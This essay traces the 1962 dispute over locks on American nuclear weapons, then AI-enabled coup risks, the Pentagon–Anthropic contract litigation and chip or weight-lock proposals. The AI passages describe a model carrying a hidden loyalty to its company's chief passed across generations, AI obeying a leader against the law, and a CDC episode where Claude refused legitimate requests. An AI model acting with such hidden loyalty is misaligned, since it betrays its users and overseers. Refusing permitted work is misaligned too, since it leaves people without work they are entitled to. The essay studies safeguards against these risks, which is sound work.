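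Holifield's argument about ships depended on the assumption that the danger came from foreigners. He evidently thought screening the custodians was enough to guard against a disturbed American, but Wiesner expected a lock to add protection.

### The date of the committee's letter

The committee had already written to Kennedy about the locks. Its notes for the session date the letter 29 May 1961, but the year was almost certainly 1962.

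According to the notes, the committee supported the President's decision to develop and install locks but worried about installing them everywhere too soon. Kennedy made that decision in April 1962. In May 1961 the committee had no reason to complain of haste, because the Pentagon's studies had only begun, Sandia had a prototype at most, and the committee was still trying to get the government to adopt the device.

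Holifield also told Lemnitzer that "the last letter we wrote" was about the locks on American weapons. The notes mention another letter to Kennedy, dated 14 May 1962, on a different subject. If Holifield was right about the order, the letter on the locks came later. The passage that mentions the letter on the locks also mentions a request for $23.3 million, almost exactly Wiesner's estimate for the broadest of his five alternatives, so its writer was thinking of the 1962 program.

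The simplest explanation is that someone typed the wrong year. Wiesner sent Kennedy his memorandum on the options on 29 May 1962, and eight days later Kennedy chose the broadest option. The committee's warning about a "premature decision" suggests that it wrote before Kennedy's order, in which case he either overruled the committee or had not yet considered its letter. But the committee may have written after the order, since Holifield mentioned the letter just after complaining that the administration had gone too far.

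### Lemnitzer's objection

Lemnitzer agreed with Holifield about American weapons and went further. He said the Joint Chiefs understood the purpose of the locks and thought them useful "in certain areas". This was already a concession, since in July 1961 the State Department lawyer John Pender had read a paper by the Chiefs as concluding that all was well with the stockpile program. Commentary reprinted by OpEdNews describes that paper as expressing suspicion of anything that might help someone "circumvent the established chain of command".

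The Chiefs now worried that it would be a mistake to move too quickly to install locks elsewhere, "or move at all" where the weapons were strictly in American custody and out of foreigners' reach. Yet they were also helping to carry out the policy, having sent McNamara an installation schedule five weeks before the session.

Lemnitzer objected mainly because a locked weapon is useless until the unlocking number arrives, and he said communications in a nuclear war were "going to be tenuous". An explosion might destroy a headquarters, or the links to it might fail, leaving American forces with "inoperative" nuclear weapons. He warned that a device officials had "hurried through" could in effect disarm the United States by keeping commanders from using their weapons effectively. He wanted the locks to prevent misuse by "other nationals" but leave enough flexibility to use the weapons when the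 need arose. He stood by these remarks a month later, when he personally approved the corrections to the transcript.

His worry was reasonable in 1962. General Partridge's task force had found NATO's headquarters and communications highly vulnerable. When Holifield asked about improvements, Lemnitzer replied that not all the new systems were working yet, though he expected them to be by the end of the year. A staff briefing that Lemnitzer sent to Bundy two days after the session lists 45 American aircraft and 48 missiles on nuclear alert under the US Air Force in Europe. These were supposed to launch quickly, so a delay in receiving the number would have affected them most.

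### Wiesner's and Agnew's replies

Wiesner had answered much of this in his memorandum of 29 May, which is attached to Kennedy's order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He argued that, at its simplest, the procedure should work wherever headquarters could send a "go code", the order to attack, and that being able to send one was "presumably a requirement if any control is to exist". He also said the government could release the number to the American custodians in advance.

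Agnew told Palevsky that the military had two objections. They thought the lock showed distrust of them, and they worried that the go code might not arrive. His answer to the second was, "You're not supposed to go unless you get the code." He saw no difference between waiting for a code and waiting for someone to give the order.

The briefing that Lemnitzer sent to Bundy supports Agnew. It emphasized that nobody could use an American nuclear weapon in Europe until the President had authorized it, and that "administrative and physical safeguards" ensured this. If so, a unit that lost its headquarters before any order arrived had no right to fire, whether or not its weapons were locked.

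An order to fire a nuclear weapon is not quite the same as the number that unlocks it. If an American unit with a nuclear weapon loses all contact with its headquarters, whether it can fire depends on what it received beforehand and on where the number is.

| What the unit has received | No lock | Lock, number kept at headquarters | Lock, number already released to the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to fire that includes the number | Can fire lawfully | Can fire lawfully | Can fire lawfully |
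| An order to fire without the number | Can fire lawfully | Cannot fire | Can fire lawfully |
| No order, but authority in advance to fire in this situation | Can fire lawfully | Cannot fire | Can fire lawfully |
| No order and no authority | Can fire, but unlawfully | Cannot fire | Can fire, but unlawfully |

Agnew's reply works when the number comes with the order, and when no one has authorized firing. If the order comes without the number, the lock can stop a lawful attack. Headquarters could avoid this by always sending the two together, but that would be harder if every weapon had a different number. The same short order could go to every unit, but each unit would also need the numbers for its own weapons.

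Lemnitzer's objection is strongest when a commander already has authority to fire. Acheson's group had allowed for the President to delegate his authority, and a commander who held it might lawfully fire without hearing from anyone. But if the lock's number had stayed at a headquarters that was then destroyed, the commander could not use that authority. Wiesner's answer was to release the number in advance as well. That would work only if someone released it before communications failed, and it would also remove the lock's protection against an unlawful launch, as the last column of the table shows.

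Lemnitzer was therefore objecting to a lock whose number stayed at headquarters throughout a war. Kennedy's order did not require this, and Wiesner had explicitly left open who would hold the number. The objection is a good argument for careful rules about the numbers but a weaker one against locking American weapons. A lock reduces readiness only slightly once its number is released, while a weapon without a lock cannot be secured quickly if a crisis makes the President doubt his commanders.

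Air Force general John Stevenson wanted flexibility, as Lemnitzer did, but he liked locks because they would let him disperse his weapons. Weapons kept at a few storage sites are easy targets, so dispersal might have saved more of them from a first attack than lost codes would have disabled. But headquarters would have had to get the codes to many more sites, so his plan would have depended even more on the communications that Lemnitzer distrusted.

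### The same rules for allies and Americans?

Holifield next complained about what he called uniformity. White House, Pentagon and State Department officials had told the committee that the United States had to follow this principle in its nuclear planning. His example was the ban on two-stage weapons, which the administration had extended from allied alert aircraft to American ones. Several committee members had protested in the letter of 14 May 1962, about two weeks after hearing of the policy at the White House.

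The officials' principle could mean that the United States should treat all its allies alike, or that American forces should accept the same limits as allied forces. Holifield mostly argued against equal treatment of allies. He said NATO's members were supposed to contribute and receive according to their abilities, so the United States could give Britain a submarine without having to give Italy one. The Atomic Energy Act also required a waiting period for certain agreements so that Congress could judge each case on its merits.

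Holifield used France as his main example of why the cases differed. He thought General de Gaulle was almost holding the country together through his personal prestige, and that de Gaulle's death would bring political chaos. A successor might sympathize with the Communists or with the Algerian terrorists. Holifield considered West Germany more stable, politically and militarily.

Lemnitzer, who had helped draft the North Atlantic Treaty, agreed that uniformity was not one of NATO's main principles. If it were, he said, the alliance would have fifteen strategic air forces. He expected allies to ask for whatever their neighbors had, which he attributed to a "me too" characteristic in human nature, and he thought the United States would have to put up with the pressure.

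Neither man quite addressed the administration's argument. In the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, Bundy had said it was desirable for NATO forces with the same missions to have the same kinds of weapons, but conceded that this was not an absolute rule. Holifield acknowledged to Lemnitzer that the President's advisers probably did not want absolute uniformity either. The session hardly discussed whether Americans should accept the same restraints as their allies, which was the issue in the dispute over locks.

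The law supported Holifield's position, because it barred only foreigners from possessing the weapons. A lock could strengthen American custody of a weapon on a Belgian runway, but on an American carrier no foreigners had possession to begin with. Holifield could also fairly object to weakening American forces merely to spare the allies' feelings.

Acheson's strategic argument applied to units of any nationality, so it favored treating them equally. But it is a better argument for locks than for the ban on two-stage weapons. A locked bomb has its full power once the unlocking number arrives, whereas an aircraft with a smaller bomb has less power even when the President has ordered it to attack. The committee could have opposed the ban and accepted the locks without contradicting itself.

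In October 1962 Kennedy relaxed a restriction, probably the two-stage ban, but he did not withdraw his order for locks on American weapons. Johnson's 1965 order left out the ships, so the committee may have had more success there, but no released record connects the change to Holifield's objection. Johnson still wanted locks on American weapons on the Continent, which Holifield had also opposed.

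### How historians explain the locks

Most short explanations of the locks begin with the allies. In slides for a talk, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) lists whom a lock is meant to stop, including enemy countries, terrorists, allies, and rogue or pressured American troops, and marks the allies as "the original motivation". Holifield's testimony strongly supports the view that Congress wanted locks because of the allies. That motive does less to explain the views of the engineers and Marvin Stern at the Pentagon, who were worrying about American crews by early 1961, and it does not explain why Kennedy included carriers.

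The National Security Archive emphasizes the danger of an ally seizing a weapon or "a psychotic" trying to fire one. This explanation fits the carriers somewhat better, since a disturbed sailor could be a danger at sea. But Wiesner's list of objectives also covered unauthorized use by American forces in a crisis or in combat, so an explanation limited to allies and psychotics leaves out a sane American officer who decides not to wait for authorization.

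In a statement to the Senate, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) described locks on weapons in remote places near potential battlefields, where they would make a weapon useless to a thief or an unauthorized user. This reasoning would apply to American and allied units alike. But Feaver was describing the later Cold War. The 1962 program, by contrast, included bombs on carriers and at bases in Britain, while the Davy Crockett, which was meant for use near the front line, had no lock.

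Feaver's earlier book, *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), is about civilian control of American nuclear weapons. An explanation based on civilian control fits the Pentagon's indifference over the Thor keys and the services' resistance to locks that civilians in the White House wanted. But at the September session, Holifield, the civilian who had done most to promote the locks, agreed with the country's top general that American weapons did not need them. He wanted Congress to control whether allies could possess nuclear weapons, and showed no interest in giving the President a physical check on American commanders.

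*Assuring control of nuclear weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) traces what its subtitle calls the evolution of permissive action links. The session supports describing the history as an evolution, because it shows that the lock's purpose changed as it gained new supporters, and that this change annoyed an earlier supporter.

The session shows that neither the committee nor the Joint Chiefs wanted locks on weapons that only Americans held, so the pressure for such locks must have come from elsewhere in the government. The weapons laboratories had already suggested considering codes for American weapons on alert, and Kennedy chose to pay for locks on American weapons even though a cheaper program would have satisfied Holifield.

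## Who might act alone with powerful AI

In 1962, a rebel colonel or an American commander who wanted to use a nuclear weapon without permission usually needed other people to load, fly or launch it, and those people could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let someone seize a country without relying on other people in this way. It covers who might try this, how, and what could stop them.

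### Leaders who would not need soldiers

Davidson and colleagues mainly fear heads of state, military officials, and leaders of the companies or government projects developing the most advanced AI. These people already control the technology or could demand access to it. Wiesner's four objectives for the 1962 locks did not include restraining the President, whose authority the locks protected.

The report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The systems of early 2025 were well short of this. With such AI, a leader could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey only him. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups, but a robot that puts a president's commands above the law would not refuse. A leader could also keep the most powerful systems to himself and use them to plan or hack while his opponents had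 only weaker ones.

A company's AI could also secretly serve its chief executive while appearing to serve its users. If AI has replaced the company's engineers and answers only to him, he could tell it to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next model. That model could then help design later models and pass the loyalty on. By the time the army buys AI to run its drones, its inspectors would be looking for a loyalty introduced several generations earlier. If the company is far ahead of everyone else, the only people able to find it may work for him.

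A coup might not require control of all the armed forces. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Small plots like this can succeed if other units don't intervene. The table lists the main routes to power and the safeguards Davidson and colleagues propose for each.

| Route | Who might take it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI that obeys one leader, even against the law | Head of state or senior officer | AI that refuses illegal orders; no single person in command of enough AI weapons for a coup |
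| Military AI with a hidden loyalty | Most likely the leader of an AI company or project | Independent audits; separate teams for each stage of development; several suppliers |
| Hacking the military's AI | Anyone with sole access to far better hacking tools | Use of those tools for defense first, with several people watching |
| Secretly building an AI-run force | Company leader, head of state or military official | Executive and legislative oversight of weapons research and of factories that could make such weapons |
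| Winning elections, spying on opponents and invoking emergency powers | Head of state | Wide access to AI that advises on strategy; a ban on government AI serving a party |

Davidson and colleagues suggest two ways to divide command of autonomous weapons. Junior officers could each control a small group, so that a general would have to persuade many of them to cooperate. Alternatively, any order for a large group of weapons to act together could require approval from several senior officials, and perhaps be subject to a court's veto. The second arrangement would restrain a president only if he could not replace the officials who refused. For a single national AI project, they suggest that the legislature approve appointments to and removals from the top positions.

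Hidden loyalties call for different safeguards, because the person giving the orders may not appear in the chain of command. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see a model's training data and internal workings. They cite an experiment in which auditing teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might also be able to remove the safeguards against one. Davidson and colleagues accept that this is a real risk, but argue that some leaders will try only if an easy opportunity arises, and that nobody can remove certain safeguards alone. Contracts are one of their examples, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. Less than a year after they wrote this, the US government tried to get an AI company to drop such terms.

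### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for analyzing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The facts of the dispute come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

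Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. If he was right, a promise to use Claude lawfully would not have protected Americans from the surveillance he feared. In an essay that January, he also warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on what democracies do with AI.

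The government feared that a company would have a say over military operations. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power over" it. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government refused to accept any restrictions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the government's position, later made the same case in more measured terms in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote that "operational uncertainty" arises when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology.

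Anthropic had no technical means of stopping a military operation that used Claude. The court found that the company's restrictions were "purely contractual", and that it could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version had a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The company could complain of a breach of contract if it learned of one.

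Anthropic's strongest influence came earlier, when it trained the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. The episode shows that a supplier's training can hinder a government's work even if no one at the company decides to interfere.

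The Pentagon could act alone much more easily. It had the model, and only the contract barred it from the two prohibited uses. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

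Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion.

Davidson and colleagues were right that the government could not rewrite the contract by itself, since Anthropic never agreed to the new terms. But the government could punish the company and buy from someone else. Having several suppliers, as they propose, makes it harder for one company's leader to subvert the military, but it also makes it easier for the government to avoid any supplier that insists on limits. Contract terms would restrain a government better if all its suppliers insisted on them, or if the law required them.

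### Two rulings on the supply-chain label

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and violated the procurement law it relied on. The court also said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

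By then the government had largely abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the military had installed it. The court found it undisputed that the company had no such access. The government still argued that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". This resembles the fear of hidden loyalties in *AI-Enabled Coups*, since a supplier could in principle tamper with a model before delivering it. But the court found no articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model. It also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before calling it a threat, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with it afterwards.

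The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government supply chains. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It was reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk that the law covered. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

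At the hearing in May, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These are reasons for caution about using any such model in war, but weaker reasons for excluding only Anthropic, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI.

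The judges' worry points to the fear that an AI system itself might act without anyone's order, a fear with no nuclear counterpart in 1960–62. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, combined this with the older fear of a human rival when it asked the White House to protect the presidency from "an out-of-control AI or rival authority".

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On the legal site Lawfare, Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words described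 the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), also on Lawfare, thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, so the September ruling stood.

The lawsuits are about whether the government may exclude and punish a supplier. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can still buy AI from companies that accept "all lawful uses". The limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance will then depend on the law and the officials who apply it.

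### Who would hold the keys to AI

Contracts and training both rely on someone choosing to comply. Some researchers want stronger controls on the chips that run AI or on a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy. Whom these controls can stop depends on who holds the keys, as with the nuclear locks.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites the nuclear precedent in general terms. It argues that safeguards prevent unauthorized use of nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and that powerful AI will need robust safeguards too, so that "rogue actors" cannot take it over. It proposes, among other measures, training models to refuse dangerous requests and checking customers' identities so that a company can cut off anyone who misuses its AI. The company could restrict anonymous customers and relax the safeguards for businesses it trusted, but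 these measures would not restrain its own leaders.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building an off-switch into each AI chip, made of thousands of independent "security blocks", mainly because thieves and smugglers can take chips to places with little oversight. A stolen chip would be of little use to someone who could not get authorization to run it. If one government issued the authorizations, the off-switch would not stop that government from running the chips alone. Petrie notes that chips could instead require cryptographic approval from several parties. No single party could then run the chips alone, but any party whose approval was essential could shut them down for everyone else.

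*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a lock on the model itself. The chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the model would run only on authorized chips unless an oversight body released a key. Researchers could still train and test the model without the key, but they could not use it elsewhere. The lock would stop thieves, as well as companies that wanted to release a model without approval. According to the paper, however, it would not prevent misuse inside the organization that trained the model. It would therefore not stop a chief executive with an obedient AI workforce, one of the people Davidson and colleagues fear most.

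A related proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would put each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could enforce rules on its use. A model's weights could leave the enclosure only in encrypted form, and perhaps only certain other devices could decrypt them. No person would need to carry a code, so whoever chose those devices and wrote the rules would have the power. Rules controlled by someone outside a company could restrain that company's leaders, for example by letting a model run only with particular safeguards in place.

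Davidson and colleagues address the insider more directly, suggesting that several people should have to approve any access to a model without guardrails. This would stop an executive acting alone, though not one whose colleagues were willing to help or afraid to refuse.

They also want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgment. They do not say who should hold it. If military AI carried out a coup for a company's leader, a president with the switch could shut the AI down. If the president himself was staging the coup, he could leave his own weapons running and switch off any that might be used against him.
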